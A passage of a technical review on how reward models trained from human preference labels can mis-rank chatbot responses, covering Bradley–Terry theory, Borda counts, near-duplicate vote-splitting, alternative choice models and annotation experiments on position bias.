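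This isn't necessarily a flaw, since someone who needs a music dictionary may well be better off with twice as many entries and a torn cover. Comparison could also expose factual errors, because two responses that give different dates for the same event can't both be right. But Hsee and Zhang (2004) found that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the differences will matter when they experience only one. Raters could likewise reward extra detail that a user who sees only one response would never miss.

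Scoring responses one at a time also has problems. Hsee (1998) compared a dinner set of 24 intact pieces with a set that had the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People shown only the smaller set put a higher value on it than people shown only the larger set put on theirs, but people shown both preferred the larger. By analogy, raters scoring responses separately might score a list of eight good suggestions higher than a list of ten good ones and two weak ones, even if they would choose the longer list in a direct comparison.

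An experienced rater's separate scores should agree with their side-by-side choices more often than a new rater's would. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) argues that people can judge an attribute on its own if they know its typical value and its range. Someone who has read hundreds of responses to similar prompts has a good idea of what a thorough one looks like.

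## Theory of what a pairwise reward model recovers

Even without context effects, the learned scores could depend on which other responses were in the candidate pool and how often raters compared each pair. Theorists study this by asking what scores a Bradley–Terry model would converge to with unlimited labels.

### The closest set of scores

Nine responses form 36 pairs, each with its own preference rate, but their nine scores have only eight independent gaps because the zero point is arbitrary. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that, in general, n − 1 free numbers have to account for n(n − 1)/2 preference rates. Most patterns of preference therefore don't fit any set of scores exactly.

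Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved what training does in that case. For each pair, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first response and q the share that the scores predict. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average of D over all pairs, weighted by how often raters compare each pair (the comparison distribution).

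If some set of scores predicts every rate exactly, D is zero for every pair, so the average is zero whatever the weights are. No other scores can give a lower average, because D is never negative. If no set of scores predicts every rate exactly, a better prediction for one pair means a worse one for another, and training gives more weight to the pairs that come up most often.

The decoy example from the consumer experiments shows how much the weights can matter. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted scores implied that 66% of raters preferred the target to the competitor, when only 50% did. The implied share falls to 54% if raters compare the target with the decoy a tenth as often as they make each of the other comparisons, and rises to 78% if they do so ten times as often.

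More labels don't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of simulated labels, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that violated it but had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 labels, the networks trained on each set came close to those scores. Their predicted preference rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the labels followed the model and 6.6 points when they didn't.

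Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is correct if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses in the dataset are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. A response's score is then the logarithm of how often it appears as a winner divided by how often it appears as a loser. A response that appears three times as often as a winner scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Developers break independence when they make the winner by editing the loser, and making the loser by damaging the winner should break it too.

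Even when the model is right, the comparison distribution matters in practice because labels are limited. In another of their simulations, pairing winners with only very weak or only very strong losers left some responses poorly connected to the rest, and the learned rankings were less accurate.

### Borda counts

A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses in the pool. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count.

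Training raises a response's score after each win, in proportion to the predicted chance that it would lose, and lowers the score after each loss, in proportion to the predicted chance that it would win. These adjustments cancel out when the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, even if the predictions for particular pairs are wrong. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted average win rate against the same rivals, so its actual average must also be higher.

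*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example about favourite colours that applies equally well to chatbot responses. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A > B > C, and 40% rank them B > C > A. If the pool contains only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. The table shows what happens when C is added and raters compare all pairs equally often.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
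|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B now gets the highest score, although the raters' preferences have not changed. With A's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A.

Every rater ranks C immediately below B, so C could be a slightly damaged copy of B. C helps B because B wins every comparison with C and A doesn't.

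The result depends on how common C is. If a developer draws both responses in each pair independently, A gets the higher score as long as C makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn.

Near-duplicates can also change the winner. If the pool gains three copies of A, so similar to A that raters split evenly between them, the Borda counts become 0.54 for A and 0.52 for B, and A wins again. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the pool. In a test with AI judges and a single prompt, near-duplicates changed the scores of a standard reward model much more than those of a reweighted one. But counting the four versions of A as one response would make B the winner again, so the method stabilizes scores but doesn't make them follow the majority.

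Whether B is the wrong winner depends on what the developer wants. A is most raters' first choice and beats both rivals head to head, which makes it what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF can fail to select the Condorcet winner. In practice, developers also penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting model during RLHF, but according to *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, this penalty doesn't fix the failures of the Borda rule. However, 40% of raters rank A last and none rank B last, so a developer who wants a response that few people dislike might prefer B.

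A third standard is how much each response benefits people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches this standard if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The ranking can differ from the standard if a response matters far more to some people than to others. In their example, most users of a chatbot that advises on university admissions have high incomes. They would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention it, although the students who need the grant would benefit a great deal from reading about it.

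No training method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons record which response won but not by how much. *AnyRank* (2026) gives a robotics example in which one control program succeeds completely 70% of the time and otherwise fails, so its average score is 0.7. It wins about 70% of comparisons with a steadier program that averages 0.85. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the worse program higher, and more data only increases the statistical confidence in that order.

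Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) partially defend standard training in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They note that raters often label each pair only once, and that if those labels are consistent with a single ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking. However, one rater's label may differ from the majority's view. Suppose a different random rater labels each pair in the 60–40 example. B then comes first 40% of the time and A 36%. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

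Xiao and colleagues also show that the scores follow the majority if several raters label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The scores then rank responses by how many rivals they beat, so A wins with two victories to B's one. The HelpSteer3-Preference team partly does this by merging several ratings into one label.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this seriously harms users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the average satisfaction users would get from the best possible chatbot with what they get from one trained with RLHF. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows exponentially with how closely raters' choices track their preferences. If developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, this worst-case ratio has no upper limit.

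In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses raters compare and the responses the chatbot gave before RLHF. Without a mismatch, the worst-case ratio grows only linearly. This is a reason to collect labels on the chatbot's own responses. If the chatbot almost never writes anything like C, C shouldn't appear in a third of the draws and determine whether A or B ranks higher.

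### Differences that raters miss

The same reversal can happen when raters agree about what makes a response good but can't always see it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with a formula for the log odds, the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A to B:

log odds = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

The reward is the value a rater would place on a response after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number that is low when the difference between two responses is hard to see. The default covers habits such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. A 50–50 split can mean the two responses are equally good, or that one is much better but raters didn't notice.

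If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted scores are just the rewards multiplied by a constant. If attention varies, there may be no scores that fit. To check, add up the log odds around a loop, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Gaps between scores would cancel and give zero. (This is the Luce product rule in logarithmic form.)

Xing's example has three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. The numbers below are for one of the scales at which the result holds.

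| Comparison | Reward gap | Attention | Log odds | Raters who choose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would have to sum to 0, and they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly puts B above A. B has the higher Borda count (0.64 against 0.60) because raters can easily see that it beats C.

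This pattern could arise when one answer is a damaged copy of another. Suppose C is B with one step missing, and A is a better answer with a completely different structure. Raters comparing B with C will quickly spot the missing step, but raters comparing A with B or C have to read both answers closely to see that A is better.

We can't tell from labels alone what has gone wrong. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the log odds are about 0.4. A might be better by 0.4 points, with attention at 1 and no default, or better by 4 points, with attention at only 0.1. A might also be worse by 1 point, with attention at 1 and a default habit that adds 1.4 in its favour. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise, but it can't distinguish these explanations because all three predict the same value. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some combination of defaults reproduces the data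 exactly.

If raters consistently favour concise answers, a Bradley–Terry model can include that habit in its scores and still fit their choices without error. The close match that Bai and colleagues found between score gaps and crowdworkers' choices therefore doesn't rule out that the scores partly measure habits.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose one response is better by 1 point, there are no defaults, and a developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. By Xing's formula, the developer needs at least 4 labels if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. Xing suggests measuring response times and running experiments that vary how much time or help raters get. If raters split evenly but show a much stronger preference when given more time, the even split was probably a sign of inattention.

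### Wrong assumptions about the choice set

In the cases so far, the training data correctly records which two responses the rater chose between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a learner assumes the wrong set of options. In their example, a shop sells a cheap, plain pack of peanuts and an expensive, flashy one with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

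Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. A means that the best option across both sets was available to the person, and B means that it was only in the set the robot assumed. The number describes how the assumed set differs from the real one. They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava, with 24 pairs of choice sets in each class. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the real set, so negative regret means that the mistake helped.

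| Class | Best option available to the person? | Assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did no harm. B3's average is high because of a few mistakes with very large regret, the largest being 24.7.

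In both A1 and A2, the person picks the same best option, so swapping the real and assumed sets turns one kind of mistake into the other and reverses its effect on regret. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

B3 is the worst class because the person's pick can be the worst option in the assumed set. In one simulation, the person chose the one of two bad routes that had slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set also contained shorter routes with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth.

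Freedman and colleagues tested only simulated routes, but similar mistakes could happen in response labelling. A rater who reads only two of four responses chooses from a smaller set than the dataset records. This mistake is class A2 if the rater read the best of the four, and B2 if not. A developer could also create a B3 mistake by pairing a rater's pick with a response the rater never saw. If the pick was the less bad of two poor responses and the new one is good, the label marks the worse response as better.

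Freedman and colleagues advise designers to err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Labelling platforms can avoid some of these mistakes more easily by recording exactly what was on the screen, although it is harder to record what the rater read.

### How wrong the model must be before rankings flip

Suppose raters compare each pair of three responses, A, B and C, equally often, and most prefer A to B. By the Borda count theorem, B still ranks above A exactly when B's win rate against C exceeds A's by more than A's margin over B. The table assumes that 70% of raters prefer A to C.

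| Prefer A to B | Prefer B to C if Bradley–Terry holds | Prefer B to C for B to overtake A |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 69% | More than 72% |
| 55% | 66% | More than 80% |
| 60% | 61% | More than 90% |
| 65% | 56% | Impossible |

A 51–49 preference can flip if the third comparison is about 3 points away from the Bradley–Terry prediction. For a 60–40 preference to flip, the comparison must be about 29 points away, which might happen if C is a damaged copy of B.

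Larger pools make it easier to overturn a majority, because the direct comparison counts for less. With nine responses, it is only one of the eight comparisons that determine each response's Borda count. If B loses to A 60–40, B can still rank higher if its average win rate against the other seven is 3 percentage points higher than A's.

However, many datasets contain only two responses to each prompt, so no cycle can form within a prompt. Cycles form across prompts instead, because the reward model treats responses to different prompts as similar. For example, preferences might form a cycle among short answers, long answers and long answers with a mistake. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that this creates a trade-off. A model that can't distinguish two responses has to give them the same score, but one that makes finer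 distinctions faces more cycles that no scores can fit. On three real preference datasets, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

Real choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model, and Xing found small but statistically significant cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena. But a wrong model can still predict well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) examines games including chess, tennis and Go, whose results don't follow a Bradley–Terry model with fixed scores. Elo ratings, which use the same formula but update players' scores after each game, still predicted results better than more complex systems in several of the datasets.

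Predictive accuracy is a weak test for flipped rankings, though. Reversing a 51–49 preference lowers accuracy on that pair by only 2 percentage points. Near-ties like this matter most in best-of-N sampling, because the highest-scoring responses may be almost equally good.

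## Theory and tests of choices among three or more responses

When raters pick the best of three or more responses, near-duplicates can split the vote, as similar candidates can in an election, and a response that most raters like less can win. Consumer research describes a related pattern called the similarity effect. Votes can't split this way when raters see only two responses, because each response is compared with only one other.

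### How the vote splits

Xu and colleagues consider a case in which 60% of raters prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. Raters don't care which response of their preferred kind they get. They choose among A1 and A2, both of the more popular kind, and B, of the other kind. The 60% split evenly between A1 and A2, so A1 and A2 each get 30% of the choices and B gets 40%.

The multinomial logit model can match these shares exactly, but only by scoring B ln(40/30), or 0.29, higher than the other two responses. If raters had seen only A2 and B, 60% would have picked A2, and the model would have scored A2 ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than B. More labels wouldn't fix this, because 30–30–40 are the raters' true shares.

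Xu and colleagues also prove when this happens on screens filled at random from a candidate pool containing both kinds. Let z be one kind's share of the pool and K the number of responses on a screen. With unlimited labels and K of at least 3, that kind gets the lower score if its support among raters is below

F = (z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K)

F is the kind's average share of the places on screens that show both kinds. If the two kinds had equal scores, the model would predict that each kind's share of picks equals its share of places. A kind that gets fewer picks than this gets the lower score. The table gives the support a kind needs.

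| Responses on screen | Kind fills 20% of the pool | 50% of the pool | 80% of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| 9 | 23% | 50% | 77% |

Improving the candidate pool can therefore make the reward model worse. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of response, and a developer trains a chatbot until 80% of its responses are of that kind. A reward model trained on labels from four-response screens will then score the other kind higher.

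Xu and colleagues simulated this mix. The chatbots learned to give the popular kind of response when trained on pairs, but the other kind when trained on larger sets. Three responses is the borderline case, because the popular kind has exactly the 60% support it needs. Xu and colleagues also proved that DPO fails under the same condition.

Inclusive learning is a training method meant to make a chatbot's responses reflect the spread of opinion among raters, but it can fail to do so even when raters compare only two responses at a time. The method scores a response by the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of writing it. If 60% of raters prefer a popular response to a rival, the chatbot must therefore be 1.5 times as likely to write the popular one. With 10 interchangeable responses of each kind, the popular kind makes up 60% of the chatbot's output, but with 10 of the popular kind and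 100 of the other, it makes up only 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

### A training test with four responses

To see whether a real reward model would fail in the same way, Xu and colleagues trained one on responses to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer just "no", while GPT-4 added a little about who Oppenheimer was. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, and was told to choose as someone who wants to learn more 70% of the time and as someone who wants a concise answer 30% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, however many GPT-4 responses it was offered.

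The researchers used two training sets of 800 queries. In one, each query came with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the other, each query came with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They trained a reward model on each set, starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested both reward models on 1,000 pairs of new responses. The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated raters about 70% of the time. The one trained on sets of four agreed less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher.

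Vote-splitting predicts this reversal. If three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the picks evenly, each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. The fitted gap is then 0.25 in favour of GPT-3.5.

This is good evidence that the failure can occur in a neural reward model as well as in theory, but we can infer little from it about how common the failure is. Xu and colleagues used one prompt, though they report similar results with others. They fixed the 70–30 split in advance instead of collecting choices from people, and they designed every four-response query to contain three near-duplicates.

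A factual question with a one-word answer probably also produces unusually similar responses. Three short stories from the same model might differ enough for a rater to love one and dislike the others, so they wouldn't simply split the votes of one group of raters. Vote splitting should be less of a problem in the Community Alignment dataset, where people picked the best of four responses, because its designers tried to make three of the four express different values.

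### Which label formats avoid the problem

Most developers train on pairs, so they would usually convert a best-of-n label into pairwise labels in which the winner beats each loser. Xu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that converting picks into pairs might give more robust results, but this particular conversion doesn't. Of the 100 raters in the first example, the 30 who pick A1 produce the label "A1 beats B" and the 40 who pick B produce "B beats A1". The 30 who pick A2 also prefer A1 to B, but their labels don't record it. A1 therefore still loses to B by 30 to 40, and the support needed on random screens is the same as in the table above.

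Full rankings recover the missing preferences. If all 100 raters rank the three responses, 60 put A1 above B and 40 put it below. Asking only for the best and worst responses, and pairing those two, takes less work. The 60 raters who like the popular kind all name B as the worst and split their "best" votes evenly between A1 and A2, so each beats B 30 times. The 40 who like B split their "worst" votes evenly between A1 and A2, so B beats each of them 20 times. This 30-to-20 ratio is the same as the 60-to-40 ratio from full rankings.

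The last two columns below count the two-way comparisons a rater would need to make, using the most efficient procedure in the worst case.

| Label and how it is used | A1's score minus B's | Comparisons for 4 responses | Comparisons for 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pick, multinomial logit | −0.29 | 3 | 8 |
| Best pick, winner beats each loser | −0.29 | 3 | 8 |
| Best and worst picks, paired | +0.41 | 4 | 12 |
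| Full ranking, split into pairs | +0.41 | 5 | 19 |

A developer could also treat a ranking as a series of picks, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two, and fit the multinomial logit model to both. In the example, this gives A1 a lead of ln 2, or 0.69, over B, which implies that 67% of raters prefer A1 to B. The first pick still splits the vote, but the second overcorrects. All 60 raters who like the popular kind pick the other popular response over B second, while the 40 who like B have already picked it, so their second pick is between the two popular responses.

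InstructGPT's rankings, which its developers split into pairs, avoid vote-splitting, unlike the best-of-four picks that Ziegler and colleagues fitted with the multinomial logit loss. Rankings are still used for some tasks. For *EditScore* (2025), a project on reward models for image editing, pairs of experts discussed five edited images and ranked them together, and the researchers split the rankings into pairwise comparisons to make a benchmark.

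However, splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't remove other context effects. If a decoy on the screen leads a rater to rank its target above a competitor, the pair made from those two responses still labels the target as preferred.

Sometimes a developer can collect only best picks. Xu and colleagues mention products that suggest several replies to a human agent who is helping a customer, where the agent's choice serves as a free label. The developer could identify near-duplicate replies and count their picks together. In the example with near-duplicates A1 and A2, they get 60 picks together against 40 for B, which gives the right order.

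### Why developers might still want larger sets

A pick from a large set can carry more information than a pick from a pair. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study labels made by picking the best of n responses and pairing it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. They assume that all raters share one hidden ranking without ties, so raters can't disagree.

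Their theory shows what the scores measure in this case. Suppose the losing response is a separate random draw from the pool, which gives nearly the same result as a random loser when n is large. In a large pool, a response's score is then approximately

(n − 1) × ln(share of the pool that the response beats)

plus a constant. Take one response that beats 90% of the pool and another that beats 50%. The gap between their scores is 0.59 if n is 2 and 1.76 if n is 4. The order is correct for any n, but the size of the gap depends on n and on how much of the pool lies between the two responses. It doesn't show how much better one is than the other.

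Wider gaps are easier to learn from a few labels. But large sets concentrate the comparisons on the best responses in the pool, so the labels contain little information about how mediocre ones compare. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, larger sets gave better accuracy when there were few labels, but with 131,072 labels, pairs were more accurate than sets of eight by up to 10 percentage points.

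They also tested responses from a Llama chatbot, labeled by an existing reward model. A new reward model trained on 2,048 labels from sets of 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 labels from pairs. The larger sets needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many responses. Pairs never overtook larger sets in this experiment, perhaps because the test comparisons depended less on the mediocre responses.

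A developer with little rater time therefore has a reason to show more responses at once. But these results depend on people sharing a ranking, which excludes the disagreement that causes vote-splitting, so they can't show whether the gain would hold among people with different tastes.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Near-duplicates can distort pairwise training in a different way. When no set of scores fits all the preference rates, near-duplicates can change the order of the responses' Borda counts. This doesn't happen in the example with A1, A2 and B. Raters prefer both A1 and A2 to B by 60–40, one set of scores fits every comparison, and adding more copies has no effect.

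In voting theory, a rule has independence of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) argues that this property would also prevent failures like the one in the four-response test. It points out that people can easily make slightly altered copies of a chatbot's responses, or of a whole model, so near-duplicates may be deliberate as well as accidental.

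Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one barely changes any score, given a dataset that accurately records raters' preferences. They prove that standard pairwise training doesn't meet this condition.

The reweighting method gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, if the possible responses are the points in a square with sides of length 1, and the data contains the three at corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the two similar responses weights of 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, and lowers the other two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison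 counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, so a group of near-duplicates has little more influence than a single response.

In their test, an AI model wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of rater who cared about these topics to different degrees. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, it gave art the highest. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-duplicates.

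Procaccia and colleagues say this case doesn't show how common the problem is, since ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct categories. Their theory also assumes many comparisons between each pair of responses, whereas raters often compare a newly generated pair just once. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses first.

The method also has drawbacks. It requires a numerical measure of similarity, and it assumes that raters value similar responses almost equally. Two sets of instructions for taking a medicine may be nearly identical by most measures of text, even though a wrong digit in the dose makes one of them dangerous. Weighting by distance also gives rare responses more influence than weighting by frequency would, which conflicts with Oko and colleagues' argument for comparing the responses that a chatbot tends to give.

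The weights also wouldn't fix best-of-n labels that a developer has already converted into pairs. If A1 has 30 wins and 40 losses against B, changing how much that comparison counts doesn't change A1's share of the wins.

### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes that, instead of scoring responses, a chatbot should choose them by a voting rule that can use chance. A lottery gives each response a probability. One lottery beats another if more raters would prefer a response drawn from the first than would prefer one drawn from the second. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats.

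If one response beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. The rule differs more from other rules when majorities form a cycle. For example, if 40% of raters rank A > B > C, 40% rank B > C > A and 20% rank C > A > B, then 60% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that scores can agree with the majority on every pair only if there is no such cycle.

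With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry model scores B highest, and a chatbot trained to maximize that score would always give B. The maximal lottery selects A 60% of the time, and B and C 20% each. A has the highest probability because C, the only response that beats it, loses heavily to B. If the pool contained two copies of A, they would split A's 60% and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

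The researchers tested the idea by training Google's small Gemma 2 2B model to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. One population had the same preferences as the 60–40 example from the discussion of Borda counts, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C. As the theory predicts, standard RLHF produced a model that almost always output blue when the data left out green, but red when the data included green. A method that approximates maximal lotteries produced a model that output blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a perfectly balanced cycle, the model trained with this method output each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model converged on a single colour.

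These were one-word answers from a list of three, so the test says little about longer responses. The rule also has drawbacks that better training wouldn't remove:

- It doesn't give a single response a score. To apply it to 16 candidates, a system would need preference estimates for all 120 pairs, whereas a reward model needs to produce only 16 scores.
- A response that 51% of raters prefer to every alternative always wins, however strongly the other 49% object to it.
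- It depends on accurate pairwise preferences. If the pairs come from split votes, with B beating A1 and A2 by 40 to 30, the maximal lottery always picks B.

### Choice models without IIA

Developers could instead keep the scores and replace the multinomial logit model with one that allows near-duplicates to split votes. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the correlated probit model, which treats the values a randomly chosen person places on the options as a draw from a joint normal distribution, so the values can be correlated. People who like "cat" will also like "feline", so the model can predict that the two responses split those people's votes.

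Pairwise labels provably can't reveal how the utilities of different responses are correlated, however many labels there are. If people are evenly divided between every two of "dog", "cat" and "feline", the pairs don't show which two are alike. A three-way choice does, because "dog" gets half the picks and the others get a quarter each. This uneven split misleads a multinomial logit model, but a probit model needs it to estimate the correlations. Best-of-three labels are enough to recover all the average utilities and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale.

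The main drawback is that the number of labels needed to estimate every correlation grows at least with the square of the number of responses, so 10 times as many responses require at least 100 times as many labels. Most responses in a chatbot dataset appear only once, so a model would have to infer their correlations from the text.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model on people's preferences for sushi, jokes and films. The task was to predict which of two items a person preferred, given how that person ranked four others. On the dataset in which everyone ranked the same sushi, the probit model trained on three-way choices was right 68% of the time and the logit model 66%. On jokes they tied at 61%, and on films they were within about a percentage point of each other. A probit model trained on pairs usually did worse than both.

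The gains are small, which suggests that differences in average popularity explain most of what is predictable about these choices. The three-way choices also came from existing rankings and ratings, so they can contain vote-splitting but not the context effects that might arise when someone looks at three options and picks one.

*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) replaces the logit model with one that uses the positions of responses in a ranking instead of numerical scores. It trains language models directly on best picks or on the top few responses in order. The model treats choices as random departures from one central ranking, so it would probably still put the rival first in a 30–30–40 split.

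To represent decoy and compromise effects, a model must let an option's score change with the other options in the set. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each option a base score and adds an adjustment for each other option, each pair of other options, and so on. Adjustments for single options can represent the attraction and similarity effects, and adjustments for pairs can represent the compromise effect. Each option added to the set doubles the number of terms per option, from 8 in a set of four to 256 in a set of nine. DeepHalo estimates the terms with a neural network and lets the researcher limit how many options can interact.

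In tests on real choices, simple adjustments accounted for most of the improvement in prediction. For travel to work in the San Francisco area, the multinomial logit model gave the option a traveller chose a geometric mean probability of 39%. Allowing each option to affect each of the others raised this to 44.2%, and DeepHalo reached 44.6%. For shopping trips, the figures were 18%, 21% and 22%. These travellers chose from at most eight familiar kinds of transport, whereas raters keep seeing new responses.

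Even if a model predicted choices perfectly, a developer wouldn't know which score to use as the reward. Xing found the same problem with attention and default habits. Here, A may beat B because A's base score is higher or because B makes A look better, and the developer can't tell which from the choices. Zhang and colleagues note that the separate terms can't be recovered without extra assumptions, so the developer would have to decide which choice set counts as neutral.

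## Annotation experiments with human raters

Theory shows how a choice set could distort a reward model, but not how much it changes real raters' labels. Experiments in which people judge chatbot responses have mostly varied where each response appears, whether raters compare responses or score them, and whether they judge the same responses twice.

### Position on the screen

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, used the same seven options. The raters' combined verdict favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. In the rest, their preferences averaged to zero. Most of the gap came from "slightly better" verdicts, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%.

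Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters favored the second response. Stronger models may have written more of the responses in second place, or the response that raters read last may have made a stronger impression. Raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for Response 1. These scores don't support the first explanation over the second, because raters had both responses in front of them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that they were instructed to review both and score each. If the second response made a stronger impression, that could have raised its score as well as the preference for it.

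Scores given to responses shown alone are better evidence. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, once side by side and once with each response by itself. Side by side, the students preferred the first response by 43% to 37%. The first responses were probably just better, because when the students saw each response alone, they gave the top score to 23% of those shown first in the pairs and 16% of those shown second.

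Another way to test for position effects is to show the same pair in both orders. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), workers from across India used their phones to compare responses in ten Indian languages, choosing A, B or a tie. Each model appeared equally often in each position. Three workers judged each pair and the majority decided, with a three-way split counting as a tie. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the order flipped, and over 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. Position therefore decided at most about one verdict in ten, and probably fewer, since workers sometimes change their minds anyway.

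In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 75 crowdworkers judge 750 pairs, following a test for AI judges that shows each pair in both orders. The crowdworkers picked the same position both times in 20% of cases, counting only the position they favoured more. This could come entirely from indecision, because someone flipping a coin would pick the first position both times in 25% of cases and the second position both times in another 25%.

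The two results are compatible if the Indian workers had easier decisions. If each worker preferred the better response 73% of the time and position had no effect, a majority of three would prefer it 82% of the time, and two such majorities would agree only 71% of the time. For 90% agreement, each worker would have to prefer the better response about 86% of the time. That rate is plausible for PARIKSHA, whose 30 models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that sometimes wrote gibberish. The workers may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would raise agreement. PARIKSHA is therefore good evidence that position rarely overturns a clear preference, but weaker evidence about close pairs.

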